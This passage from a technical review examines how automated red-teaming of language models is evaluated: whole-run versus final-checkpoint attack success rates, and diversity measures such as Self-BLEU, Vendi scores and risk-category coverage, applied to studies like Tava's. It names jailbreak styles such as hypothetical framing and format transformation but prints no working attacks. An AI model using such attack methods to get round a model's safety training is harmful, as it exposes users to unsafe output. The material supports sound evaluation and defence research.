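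In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) generate each new training attack at a temperature of either 1 or a random value between 0.5 and 2. They also reuse old attacks from a store. The success rate in a log of these attacks would not be the attacker's rate at any one temperature, even if the attacker had stopped improving long before.

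Exploration bonuses may leave the final attacker favouring attacks that were recently new over attacks that reliably work. Hong and colleagues add a reward for attacks that differ from all earlier ones in the run, along with a bonus for randomness. If a familiar attack scores 0.9 for toxicity and 0.1 for novelty, while an unfamiliar one scores 0.4 and 0.8, training favours the unfamiliar attack, although it is less effective. The bonus no longer applies once training ends, but the attacker still generates attacks as it did at that point.

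Beutel and colleagues also reward attacks for being different, but their attacker receives its own earlier attempts as input before it writes the next one. An evaluator can therefore supply this history after training too. The success rate may depend on whether the evaluator does so, and on whether the rate covers first attempts or later ones.

If the target is also being trained and learns to resist as fast as the attacker improves, the logged success rate can stay flat while the attacker becomes much stronger. Evaluators therefore often compare attacker checkpoints against a target whose weights are frozen.

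### Three runs measured both ways

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reports whole-run and fixed-attacker success rates for the same three runs. The paper is mainly about whether attacks become more alike when the attacker trains together with its target, as Bullwinkel and colleagues had reported. Its success rates can also be used to estimate how much of the gap between the two rates comes from averaging.

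The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the target was the smaller Phi-4-mini. Both models have publicly available weights. Each run had 12 rounds. In each round, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 goals, a classifier judged the target's responses, and the program updated the attacker. The updated attacker then wrote another 16 attacks per goal and received a second update. The program then trained the target to refuse a sample of the successful attacks and to keep answering some harmless requests. In total, each run included 24 attacker updates and produced 36,864 attacks.

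Progress was slow at first because the attacker learns nothing about success from a goal where all 16 attacks fail. The share of goals it could learn from rose from 39% to 89%. The median success rate rose from about 4% over the first three updates to 40.1% over the last three, so each log contains many attacks from weak early versions of the attacker.

To measure fixed attackers, Tava saved a checkpoint after every update and had it write eight attacks for each of 26 other goals. These attacks went to the target as it was before any training. The table compares the whole-run rates with the success of the final checkpoint's first attack on each goal. The last row comes from a second set of attacks by the same final checkpoints.

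| Measurement | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run: 96 training goals, target as it stood at the time | 33.5% | 17.3% | 25.2% |
| Final checkpoint: 26 other goals, frozen original target | 73% | 58% | 81% |
| Final checkpoint, second set of attacks | 85% | 58% | 77% |

In each run, the final checkpoint's success rate is between two and just over three times the rate over the whole run. Across the three runs combined, 25.3% of the training attacks succeeded, compared with 70.5% of the final checkpoints' first attacks.

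Averaging explains roughly a third of the difference. Over the last three updates of each run, the attackers wrote 13,824 attacks, and 5,616 of them (40.6%) succeeded. Leaving out the earlier versions of the attacker thus raises the rate by about 15 points. These attacks still came from training, so they used the training goals and faced a target that had already been through ten or eleven rounds of its own training. The true effect of averaging may be somewhat larger, because the final checkpoint wrote none of these attacks and was probably a little better than the versions that did.

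The other 30 points or so come from the change in conditions, which leaves the opponent, the goals, or both as the cause. Sampling temperature is ruled out because the attacker used a temperature of 1 in both training and the tests. An exploration bonus is ruled out because the attacker's reward depended only on success, apart from the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

The opponent is the more likely explanation. The attacker had practised each training goal 384 times, which should have made it better at those goals than at the other 26. The two sets of goals also seem to have been about equally hard at the start. The untrained attackers succeeded in 20 of 624 attacks (3.2%) on the 26 goals, while the first three batches of training attacks in each run succeeded at rates between 2.6% and 5.3%. But 20 successes are few, and goals that are equally hard for an untrained attacker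 may not be equally hard for a trained one. Testing the final checkpoints on the 26 goals against the trained target would separate the two causes. Tava did not report such a test, and the study had no comparison run in which the target stayed fixed throughout.

The rates for the final checkpoints are also imprecise. With 26 goals, one success more or less changes the rate by almost four points, and a measured rate of 73% is compatible with a true rate of about 54% to 86%. Run 1 had the highest whole-run rate but the second-highest final rate, which looks like the reversal between A and B. In the second set of attacks, however, Run 1 had the highest rate. The data therefore show a large gap between whole-run and final rates but no clear reversal.

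The whole-run rates look far more precise. If the 36,864 attacks in a run were independent, the standard error would be about a quarter of a percentage point. This precision does not help someone who wants to use the final checkpoint, because each rate combines results from 24 attackers facing 12 versions of the target.

Run 1 also shows why the choice of checkpoint matters. After the eighth round, its attacker succeeded on its first attempt for 92% of the 26 goals, more than in either test of the final checkpoint. The attacker may have been stronger then, or this sample of attacks may have been lucky. Tava had prepared for a collapse like B's. The program would have stopped a run if ASR@8 had reached 50% and then stayed at or below 10% for four checkpoints in a row. None of the three runs met this condition.

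The study has other limits. Tava had planned more rounds of training but stopped after seeing results for the 26 goals, partly because of the budget. The final rates come from those same 26 goals, and the 380 goals set aside for a final test were not used. The same classifier judged success in training and in testing, and no person checked its decisions, so an attacker that had learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes would have high success rates in both.

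### Which attackers supplied the scored attacks

After training, Lee and colleagues sampled 10,000 new attacks from each attacker and reported the share that drew a toxic response. For tests on other targets, they sampled 1,024 attacks from each attacker and averaged the results over five runs.

Their method also shows that a training run can produce useful attacks even if its final checkpoint has a low success rate. In the first stage, an attacker explores, and the program stores its successful attacks that read like natural language. In the second stage, the program discards this attacker and trains a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate the stored attacks. Against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, 11.57% of the first attacker's new attacks succeeded, compared with 85.16% of the second's. For Llama-2-7b-chat, the first stage took almost 42 hours and collected 9,021 attacks, and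 the second took about two more hours.

Readers cannot tell from a measure's name which attackers supplied the attacks, so they have to check the description of the experiment. Hong and colleagues call their whole-run rate "quality", Zhao and colleagues call theirs the "attack success rate", and Lee and colleagues call their fixed-attacker rate the "toxicity rate".

| Paper | Attackers that wrote the scored attacks | Attacks behind the figure |
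|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Every version in the run | 100,000 or 40,000, depending on the task |
| Zhao and colleagues | Every version in the run | 512,000, or 384,000 against larger targets |
| Lee and colleagues | The trained attacker, sampled afterwards | 10,000, or 1,024 in tests on other targets |
| Padmakumar and colleagues | The checkpoint with the highest validation success | Varies with the set of goals |
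| Tava | Both: every version in the run, and the final checkpoint | 36,864 per run, and 26 first attempts per run |

Five papers are too few to show which practice is most common, but they show that a comparison between papers can easily mix the two kinds of rate. Hong et al. and Lee et al. both tested the curiosity-driven method on Dolly-v2-7b, an older open model, and used the same type of toxicity classifier. Readers might therefore compare the two results directly, although one covers an entire training run and the other covers a trained attacker.

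This difference does not explain every disagreement between such papers. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, Hong and colleagues found 196 successful attacks during training, whereas Lee and colleagues found none among 10,000 attacks by an attacker trained with the same method. Lee and colleagues also searched the log of their own training run with this method and found no attack good enough to store, so their attacker did not lose successful attacks by the end of training. The disagreement must have another cause. It may be the judge, because the two teams used different classifiers for this target and the 196 successes were already doubtful.

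## How diversity and distinct attacks are measured

A success rate counts every successful attack, including copies. The bank's log contains 600 successes but only 90 distinct ones, and an attacker that wrote one working text 600 times would have the same success rate. Researchers therefore also measure how much the attacks differ, or count the distinct ones.

Three invented requests show how the measures work: "tell me the customer's phone number", "tell me the customer's home address" and "how could I ring this client". The first two ask for different things in almost the same words. The third asks for the phone number, as the first does, but in different words.

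### Shared words

BLEU, a score from research on machine translation, measures how much of a text's wording also appears in a set of reference texts. It finds the share of the text's word sequences that occur in the references, usually for sequences of one to four words, and takes the geometric mean of these shares. A text shorter than the references loses points. Self-BLEU compares each attack t in a set V with all the others and averages the n results:

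$$\text{Self-BLEU}(V)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t\in V}\text{BLEU}\big(t,\,V\setminus\{t\}\big).$$

A low Self-BLEU means varied wording. For simplicity, this example counts only two-word sequences. Each "tell me" request has five of them and shares three with the other, so it scores 0.6. The request about ringing the client shares none and scores 0, so the average, Self-BLEU, is 0.4. By this measure, the two requests for the phone number are entirely different, while the requests for a phone number and an address are mostly alike.

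### Distance between embeddings

A sentence embedding φ(x) is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Subtracting it from 1 gives a distance, and the mean over all pairs is

$$D(V)=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left[1-\frac{\phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x_j)}{\|\phi(x_i)\|\,\|\phi(x_j)\|}\right].$$

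Suppose the similarity is 0.9 between the two requests for the phone number, 0.8 between the two "tell me" requests and 0.7 for the remaining pair. The distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and their mean is 0.2. The paraphrases are now the closest pair.

The mean pairwise distance can hide a lot of repetition. A set of 100 attacks made up of 50 copies each of two unrelated texts has a mean distance of 0.51, slightly higher than the 0.50 for a set of 100 different attacks that are each at a distance of 0.5 from every other.

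The Vendi score separates these two sets. It starts from a table K of the similarities between all n attacks, with ones on the diagonal, and uses the eigenvalues λ of K/n, which add up to 1:

$$\text{Vendi}(V)=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big).$$

The score is the effective number of different attacks. For two attacks with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2, so the score is 2 if the attacks are unrelated, 1 if they are identical and 1.38 if their similarity is 0.8. The set with two repeated texts scores 2, and the set of 100 different attacks scores about 19.

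The choice between these measures affects published comparisons. At a success rate of about 87%, the mean embedding distance of Zhao and colleagues' method was only 5% higher than that of the curiosity-driven method, but its Vendi score was 45% higher. (Their Vendi scores are below 1, which the formula does not allow, so the paper must use a rescaled version.)

An attacker can also raise its mean distance without becoming more varied in other ways. If it finds one text far from everything else it has written, another copy of that text is still far from most of its earlier attacks. Zhao and colleagues tested a version of their attacker rewarded for its mean distance from all earlier attacks instead of its distance from the 16 most similar ones. Its mean distance rose from 0.391 to 0.411, but its variety fell on the other three measures. Some of these changes are no larger than the variation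 between training runs.

*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) reports distance from a starting prompt alongside ASR, a diversity score and another embedding distance. Distance from a starting prompt can show how far the attacker has changed a prompt, but not how varied the attacks are, since twenty attacks could all be far from their starting prompts and still be close to each other.

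### Categories and distinct attacks

If a judge can sort attacks into categories, the evaluator can measure how evenly they are spread. With q_c as the share of attacks in category c, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_c q_c\ln q_c,$$

and exp(H) is the effective number of categories. Coverage is simpler, because it is just the share of categories that contain at least one attack, or at least some minimum number. Suppose that 97 of 100 attacks fall in one category and one falls in each of three others. Coverage of the four categories is 100%, but the effective number of categories is only 1.18.

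Counting distinct attacks requires a rule for merging near-duplicates. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, list the two-word sequences in each attack, B(x), and compute

$$J(x,y)=\frac{|B(x)\cap B(y)|}{|B(x)\cup B(y)|}.$$

A new success counts as unique if its similarity to every earlier success is below 1/3. The two "tell me" requests share three of their seven different sequences, a similarity of 0.43, so the rule merges them. The request about ringing the client shares none, so it counts separately, making two distinct attacks. If the request for the phone number came before the request for the address, the rule drops the address request, and both remaining attacks ask for the phone number.

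### Three hard cases

The measures give different results for paraphrases of one idea, one idea applied to many topics, and varied attacks that all fail. Each case in the table is a hypothetical set of twenty attacks, not filtered for success.

| Measure | Paraphrases of one idea | One disguise, twenty topics | Varied attacks that all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU | Varied | Repetitive if the disguise makes up most of the text | Varied |
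| Mean embedding distance | Repetitive if the paraphrases have similar embeddings | Usually varied, because the topics differ | Varied |
| Vendi score | Depends on whether K compares words or embeddings | Depends on K in the same way | Varied |
| Coverage of topics | One topic | Up to twenty topics | High |
| Coverage of attack styles | One style | One style | High |
| Distinct attacks, merged by shared words | Up to twenty | As few as one | Up to twenty |

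If one disguise works on twenty topics, an engineer who can block the disguise would count one weakness, while a colleague who needs to know which topics are exposed would count twenty. Either count can be right, so a diversity score is useful to each of them only if it measures the kind of difference that person cares about.

### Why researchers usually score only the successes

Random sentences would score well on every text-based measure in the table, even if none of them worked as attacks. Zhao and colleagues therefore calculate their main diversity measures only on attacks whose responses the classifier rates as more likely unsafe than safe.

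With this filter, the mean distance can be misleading or undefined when there are few successes. Suppose one attacker succeeds twice in 1,000 attempts, with two attacks at a distance of 0.9 from each other. Another succeeds 200 times, with ten copies each of 20 different attacks, and any two different attacks are 0.6 apart. The mean distance is 0.90 for the first attacker and 0.57 for the second, even though the second found more distinct attacks. With a single success, there are no pairs to compare, so the mean distance is undefined.

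Zhao and colleagues put their untrained baseline in a group of its own because only 0.1% of its attacks succeeded. It scored 0.533 on their word-overlap scale, where higher values mean more variety. This was close to the 0.570 of the curiosity-driven method, which had an 87% success rate. On embedding distance, the baseline scored 0.018 and the curiosity-driven method scored 0.360. A reader who saw only the word-overlap scores might conclude that the two produced successful attacks that were similarly varied.

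Failed attacks that the judge wrongly passes also count as successes, and they can make an attacker look more varied than it is. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of failures, 1,000 varied failures produce about ten varied false successes. An attacker whose only real success is one repeated text would appear to have found about eleven different successful attacks. Human reviewers checked 140 attacks that Hu and colleagues' judge had passed and found a harmful response for 118. The other 22 would have counted towards diversity as much as the real successes.

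### Counts grow with the number of attacks

A longer run finds more distinct attacks even if the attacker never changes. Let p_i be the probability that one new attack is a success of type i. The reasoning behind ASR@k applies here too, with types of attack in place of goals, so the expected number of distinct types among n attacks is

$$\mathbb{E}[K_n]=\sum_i\left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right].$$

The table applies this formula to two invented attackers, each with a success rate of 40%.

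| Attacker's successes | 10 attacks | 100 attacks | 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten types, 4% each | 3.4 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| One type at 30%, a hundred types at 0.1% each | 2.0 | 10.5 | 64.2 |

An attacker with ten equally common attack types finds more distinct types in a short run than an attacker with many rare types, but the second attacker has found far more after 1,000 attacks. A count of distinct attacks should therefore be reported with the number of attempts, and a curve showing the count at several numbers of attempts is better still.

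Self-BLEU rises with sample size because each attack has more reference texts to match, so a larger set looks less varied. The Vendi score cannot exceed the number of attacks in the set, which puts small sets at a disadvantage. Mean pairwise distance has the same expected value at any sample size, but it is very noisy in small samples.

Comparing random subsets of equal size removes this effect. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, define

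$$\text{Self-BLEU}^{(k)}(V)=\mathbb{E}_{W}\big[\text{Self-BLEU}(W)\big],$$

where W is a random subset of k successful attacks from V. They estimate it by averaging over 100 subsets. Earlier work, including that of Perez and colleagues, had used a single subset, which makes the result depend more on the luck of the draw. Averaging does not remove the luck of the original run, however. If a run happened to miss a whole type of attack, all 100 subsets will miss it too.

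The same approach works for distinct attacks, and there is an exact formula. If the log contains N successes, of which m_i belong to type i, the expected number of types in a random subset of k is

$$\sum_i\left[1-\binom{N-m_i}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}\right].$$

Suppose a competitor's log has 100 successes of 50 distinct types, and the bank's has 600 successes of 90 types. If one of the bank's types accounts for 511 successes and the others have one each, a random sample of 100 successes from its log would contain about 16 types. If the 90 types are about equally common, the sample would contain about 63. The totals alone therefore can't show whether the bank's log is much less varied than the competitor's or somewhat more varied.

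The subsets used to compare attackers can contain equal numbers of successes or equal numbers of attempts. Comparing equal numbers of successes measures how varied the working attacks are, regardless of the success rate. Comparing equal numbers of attempts measures how many distinct successes each attacker finds for the same effort, which matters more to an engineer with a fixed budget.

### Attack styles and risk categories

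Wang, Xue and colleagues (*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, 2025) argue that distance between texts is a poor measure of coverage, because two attacks can have very different wording, or distant embeddings, and still use the same strategy to cause the same kind of harm. They instead sort attacks into a grid of 14 risk categories, such as privacy and violent crime, and 11 attack styles, such as role play and deliberate misspelling. Twenty paraphrases of the same attack would fill only one of the 154 cells, while one attack style applied to every risk category would fill 14.

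For each cell, the program keeps the attack x whose response y has the highest harmfulness score r(x, y), which runs from 0 to 1. With R as the set of kept attacks, the two measures are

$$\text{QD-Score}=\sum_{x\in R}r(x,y),\qquad \text{Coverage}=\frac{|R|}{154}.$$

This version of coverage has no threshold for success, so a failed attack can fill a cell. Against Gemma-2-9B, the unmodified benchmark prompts covered 12% of the grid but had a QD-Score of only 2.2, or about 0.12 per filled cell, so most of those cells probably contained failures.

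Wang and colleagues trained four attackers, each specializing in some of the styles. They compared these attackers with the 2024 method of Lee, Kim and colleagues, which uses text distances to keep its stored attacks varied.

| Target | Coverage: four specialists | Coverage: 2024 method | QD-Score: four specialists | QD-Score: 2024 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 74% | 102.2 | 80.2 |
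| Gemma-2-9B | 98% | 75% | 93.9 | 77.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98% | 80% | 130.2 | 101.3 |

The specialists have higher QD-Scores on Gemma and Llama because they fill more cells, not because their attacks are stronger on average. Dividing each QD-Score by the number of filled cells gives an average on Gemma of about 0.62 for the specialists and 0.67 for the 2024 method. On Llama, the two averages are nearly equal.

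The results show that an attacker trained on text distance can leave about a quarter of such a grid empty. They are weaker evidence that the grid is the better measure of coverage, because the specialists were rewarded for matching the same categories that the score counts. Wang and colleagues also had a separate model, not used in training, relabel the attack styles. The specialists' QD-Scores fell by between 2% and 10%, but they stayed ahead on all three targets. Their lead is therefore unlikely to have come from the quirks of one style judge, but the new labels used the same 11 styles. A different list of styles might give a different result, and the paper leaves that test to future work.

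A grid also misses variety within its cells. A thousand different role-play attacks on privacy fill only one cell, just as a single attack would. The grid also has no cell for a weakness that nobody included in the list.

### Coverage, diversity and fidelity together

Hu and colleagues combine several of these measures. They give the attacker a written policy, such as a ban on revealing private information, instead of a list of specific goals. Their 14 policies match Wang and colleagues' risk categories. An attack succeeds only if the judge labels all five sampled responses unsafe.

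For English attacks under P policies, their coverage measure is

$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\mathbf{1}(x_p>N),$$

where x_p is the number of unique successes under policy p. N is 1,000 for a budget of 10,000 attacks, so a policy counts as covered if more than 10% of the attacks are unique successes. This is a far stricter requirement than one attack per cell. The paper's experiments used 20,000 attacks per policy and kept the 10% threshold. That makes coverage harder to achieve, because the share of attacks that are unique tends to fall as a run grows.

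Their diversity score is the average number of topics per policy, found by clustering the embeddings of up to 1,000 successes. Fidelity measures how closely the attacks resemble what real users write. It relies on perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text easy to predict:

$$\text{Fidelity}=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{users}}}{\text{PPL}_p}.$$

If real users' prompts have a perplexity of 20 and the attacks have 40, fidelity is 0.5. The team computes perplexity with a version of GPT-2 that it trained further on real prompts.

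The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B. The diversity data are training examples with the most similar attacks removed, and the fidelity data train the attacker to prefer successful attacks with low perplexity.

| Attacker | Policies covered | Average ASR | Topics per policy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9 of 14 | 21.1% | 196.1 | 0.475 |
| Untrained, prompted for new topics | 8 of 14 | 16.3% | 225.3 | 0.474 |
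| Trained on ordinary data | 13 of 14 | 56.2% | 181.9 | 0.433 |
| Trained on diversity data | 12 of 14 | 52.5% | 346.4 | 0.436 |
| Trained on ordinary and fidelity data | 12 of 14 | 50.9% | 169.2 | 0.553 |
| Trained on diversity and fidelity data | 12 of 14 | 48.4% | 321.0 | 0.506 |

Ordinary training more than doubled the attack success rate (ASR) but reduced both variety and fidelity. Switching to diversity data raised the number of topics by 90% but lowered ASR by 3.7 percentage points and the number of policies by one. Adding fidelity data to ordinary training raised fidelity from 0.433 to 0.553, but ASR fell by 5.3 points and the number of topics by 7%. The objectives conflict, although in these tests a large gain in variety came with a fairly small drop in ASR. Someone looking only at ASR would have chosen ordinary training, which had almost the fewest topics.

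The attacker trained on both diversity and fidelity data beat the untrained one on all four measures. Part of its lead in topics may come from sample size, because samples are capped at 1,000 successes but can be smaller. If the untrained attacker had only 200 successes under some policy, it could not have more than 200 topics there. The comparison between the attacker trained on ordinary data and the one trained on diversity data is more reliable because their success rates are similar.

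### Length, embedding model and duplicate threshold

Longer attacks can look more varied simply because they are longer. Suppose two attacks share a ten-word opening and nothing else. If each continues for five more words, their similarity on Hu and colleagues' two-word measure is 0.47, and the rule merges them. If each continues for 90 more words instead, their similarity is 0.05, and both count as unique. Length can also affect embeddings, but the direction of the effect depends on the model and on which part of the text varies.

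This may have affected Zhao and colleagues' comparison, because their method wrote slightly longer attacks than its rivals. They also report the number of distinct word sequences divided by the total number, a ratio they describe as insensitive to sentence length. In the group with success rates near 69%, their method scored much higher than the curiosity-driven method on the word-based Vendi score (0.964 to 0.559), but slightly lower on the share of three-word sequences that were distinct (0.648 to 0.673). However, this share tends to fall as the amount of text grows, so it may penalize the longer attacks.

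Matching the attacks by length is a more direct check. The evaluator sorts each attacker's successes into bands, such as 1 to 20 words and 21 to 40 words, and draws the same number from each band for both attackers. If the difference in diversity disappears, it was due to length or something correlated with length. If it remains, length doesn't explain it, at least within the range where both attackers have successes. The check can also remove a real difference, since an attacker that tells elaborate stories will write longer texts than one that asks directly. Cutting every attack to its first 20 words would be simpler, but it might leave only the shared openings.

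Embedding models also differ in how they spread texts out, so a distance of 0.3 can separate two topics in one model and two wordings of the same request in another. Hu and colleagues cluster attacks with DBSCAN, which groups texts in dense regions, where many lie within a chosen distance ε of one another. A large ε tends to put everything in a single cluster, and a small one makes almost every attack its own topic. The number of topics changed as ε varied from 0.1 to 0.5, but the attacker trained on diversity data still scored higher than the one trained on ordinary data. The ranking of the two attackers is therefore more trustworthy than the figures of 346.4 and 181.9, which apply only at an ε of 0.3. DBSCAN also leaves some texts outside every cluster, and the paper counts each as a separate topic, so a few incoherent attacks can raise the score.

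The threshold for near-duplicates affects counts in a similar way, and the order of the log can too. Suppose one attack is similar to two others that are not similar to each other. A program that compares each new attack only with those it has kept will count one distinct attack if the attack similar to both comes first, but two if it comes last. Hu and colleagues chose their threshold of 1/3 by inspecting examples and do not claim that it suits every application. With a different threshold, the bank could count more or fewer than 90 distinct attacks among its 600 successes.

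## Diversity of a whole training run and of a fixed attacker

Diversity measures compare the attacks in a set, regardless of which version of the attacker wrote them. A training log contains attacks from many versions, so changes from one version to the next count as diversity. For example, an attacker that writes one text repeatedly but switches to a new one every Monday would produce 52 distinct texts in a year's log, but anyone who used it on a given day would get only one.

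### Splitting the pooled distance

If a log's variety is measured by mean embedding distance, a short derivation shows how much of it comes from such changes. Suppose the run is divided into phases, and let w_t be the share of attacks from phase t. If each embedding φ is scaled to length 1, the cosine distance between two attacks is 1 − φ·φ′. Let μ_t be the average embedding in phase t, and let μ = Σ w_t μ_t be the average over the whole log.

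If two attacks come independently from phase t, the expected value of φ·φ′ is μ_t·μ_t, so their expected distance is

$$D_t=1-\|\mu_t\|^2.$$

By the same reasoning, two attacks from anywhere in the log have an expected distance of 1 − ‖μ‖². Subtracting the average of D_t from this leaves Σ w_t‖μ_t‖² − ‖μ‖², which is the same as Σ w_t‖μ_t − μ‖². Therefore

$$D_{\text{pool}}=\underbrace{\sum_t w_t D_t}_{\text{average spread within a phase}}+\underbrace{\sum_t w_t\|\mu_t-\mu\|^2}_{\text{spread between phase averages}}.$$

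(Independent draws can pick the same attack twice, which a mean over distinct pairs rules out, but the difference is negligible in a log of thousands.)

The spread between phase averages is never negative, so the pooled distance is at least as large as the average distance within a phase. Someone who runs the final checkpoint needs to know how varied that checkpoint is. If the attacker has become less varied during training, the pooled distance overstates the final checkpoint's variety, both because the earlier phases were more varied and because the phases differ from one another.

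Pooled distance can also understate the diversity of the final attacker. Suppose an attacker writes one text for four phases, and in the fifth writes that text and four unrelated ones equally often. Its pooled distance is 0.29, but its final distance is 0.80.

### Two attackers and two rankings

Attacker C trains for five equally long phases and uses a single new template in each. Attacker D mixes the same four templates equally from start to finish. Suppose all the templates work equally well, and two attacks are at distance 0 if they share a template and 1 if they don't. The expected distance is then the chance that two randomly chosen attacks use different templates.

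| Attacker | Average within phases | Between phases | Whole run | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| D | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

C's log contains five templates in equal shares, so two attacks drawn at random from it match with probability 1/5. C ranks first when attacks are pooled over the whole run, but its final checkpoint produces one template, while D's produces four.

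C's pooled score also depends on how long it trains. The score would be 0.67 after three phases, which is below D's, and 0.90 after ten, although C never writes more than one template at a time. A team that has kept its log can detect this by calculating the distance for each round separately, without generating new attacks.

Differences between goals can inflate a pooled distance in the same way. If an attacker wraps every request in the same story, its attacks will still look varied when some ask for phone numbers and others for ransom notes. That variety comes from the evaluator's list of goals, so to measure the attacker's own variety, an evaluator should compare only attacks with the same goal.

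### How much variety a trained attacker keeps

Attack diversity retention (ADR), the measure that Tava uses for the three runs described earlier, compares attacks on the same goal from one checkpoint at a time. Let d_b(u) be the mean cosine distance between the valid attacks on goal b after u updates. Then

$$\text{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}.$$

An ADR of 1 means the attacker is as varied as it was before training, and 0.75 means it has lost a quarter of that variety. An attack is valid if it has between 20 and 1,499 characters and does not open with a refusal. One of the 26 test goals was excluded because the untrained attacker wrote fewer than two valid attacks for it.

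Bullwinkel and colleagues reported a loss of variety that two recent remedies had failed to prevent. Tava counted a run as reproducing this loss only if its ADR and the whole 95% confidence interval were below 0.75. The attacker's success rate also had to be at least ten percentage points above the untrained attacker's. This condition excluded attackers that had broken down and wrote the same useless text every time.

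| Check | ADR, Run 1 | ADR, Run 2 | ADR, Run 3 | Length-matched, Run 1 | Length-matched, Run 2 | Length-matched, Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 4 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.29 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Round 8 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.755 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Round 12 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

All three runs first met the criterion at round 12. By then the attackers had lost 37% to 39% of their spread, while their success rates had risen steeply. In every run, attacks at the last checkpoint were closer together than the untrained attacker's on at least 22 of the 25 goals.

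Near-duplicates, with a cosine similarity above 0.95, made up 13% to 21% of the final attacks, compared with at most 4.5% before training. Counting only near-duplicates would have missed much of the change in diversity.

Length explains part of the loss of variety, because the attacks grew longer during training and even the untrained attacker's longer attacks were closer together than its shorter ones. Matching pairs of attacks by length, in three bands, removes about a fifth of the loss at round 12. The upper ends of the length-matched intervals were 0.84, 0.75 and 0.80, so there is still clearly a loss of variety, but it may be less than a quarter.

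The correction is incomplete because the top band has no upper limit and contains nearly all the late attacks in Runs 1 and 3. Run 2 is better evidence that length is not the main cause, because its average attack length grew by only 16%, from 222 to 258 characters, yet it had the lowest ADR of the three.

Early in training, two of the attackers became more varied than at the start. Run 1 reached an ADR of 1.41 after one update and stayed above 1 for eight updates, and Run 2 reached 1.66 after two updates. Perhaps an attacker stops producing its original kinds of attack before it converges on new ones. A whole-run measure would include these varied early attacks, most of which failed.

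The values also fluctuate. Run 1 fell to 0.66 at update 16 and recovered to 0.83 two updates later. Tava decided to end training after the intervals at update 22 had all fallen below 0.75, so the values may have been temporarily low when the runs ended. But the decline over the 24 updates is too steady for the stopping decision to have created it.

ADR covers all valid attacks, including those that fail. In the follow-up study *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) reports that the successful attacks are less varied than the full set, so a user who keeps only the successes gets even less variety than ADR suggests. The study attributes the narrowing to a reward that depends only on success. New attacks resembling earlier successes succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those resembling earlier failures, so the reward persistently favored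 staying close to what had worked.

### A change of style that looks like variety

The types of successful attacks in Tava's training logs also changed. Software assigned each attack to the nearest of seven descriptions of attack families. Hypothetical framing, which presents a request as fiction or a thought experiment, rose from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. Format transformation, which asks for the content in another form, such as a translation or a list, fell from 53% to 16%.

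Pooling the early and late successes would count this shift as variety. The last column below shows the chance that two random successes belong to different families, calculated from the published shares of all seven.

| Successes | Hypothetical framing | Format transformation | Other five families | Chance that two differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three updates | 14% | 53% | 32% | 0.66 |
| Last three updates | 63% | 16% | 21% | 0.56 |
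| Equal mix of both | 39% | 34% | 27% | 0.70 |

The equal mix scores higher than either period alone. The scores within each period average 0.61, and the remaining 0.10 or so comes from the change of favourite between them. Weighting the periods by their actual numbers of successes, 541 early and 5,616 late, gives 0.60, which is closer to the late attackers' 0.56 but still too high.

Even the 0.56 figure combines results from three different attackers. At the final update, hypothetical framing made up 79% of Run 1's successes but only 32% of Run 3's, and Run 3's successes were spread over four sizeable families. The chance that two successes came from different families was about 0.36 in Run 1 and 0.74 in Run 3. A user who received Run 1's attacker would get much less variety of this kind than the average of the runs suggests.

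Yet Run 1 and Run 3 both had an ADR of 0.63. One possible reason is that Run 3's attacker used different families for different goals, which ADR ignores because it compares only attacks on the same goal. The labels may also be too crude to settle the matter. An attack that combines several techniques gets only one label, and no person checked the labels.

### Distinct finds as the yield of a run

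For someone who wants the attacks themselves, the differences between phases count as real variety. C's log contains five working templates and D's contains four, so an engineer patching the target would be right to prefer C's. The number of distinct successes is a valid measure of a run's yield if the report also states the budget, the rule for merging near-duplicates and the number of runs.

Hong and colleagues measure diversity on random subsets of the successful attacks from the whole training run. The novelty reward of their curiosity-driven attacker also covers the whole run, so the attacker is rewarded for moving on to new texts.

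One of their baselines instead rewards variety among the target's responses within the current batch, but the responses it drew were less varied over the whole run. Hong and colleagues suspect that it kept drawing responses like those in earlier batches. A reward based on everything earlier in the run is therefore well suited to producing a varied log. Their scores don't show whether the final curiosity-driven checkpoint was also the more varied attacker.

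Their best-known result is the 196 prompts that drew responses classed as toxic from LLaMA2-7b-chat. They do not state how many attempts this took, but their other instruction-following runs had about 40,000 attempts each, and they describe the set-up as otherwise the same. The 196 prompts are therefore probably about 0.5% of attempts, or about 0.16% if the count combines the three random seeds they used elsewhere.

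A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 200 would produce about 200 false successes in 40,000 attempts. The published examples are doubtful enough that such errors could account for much, perhaps all, of the yield.

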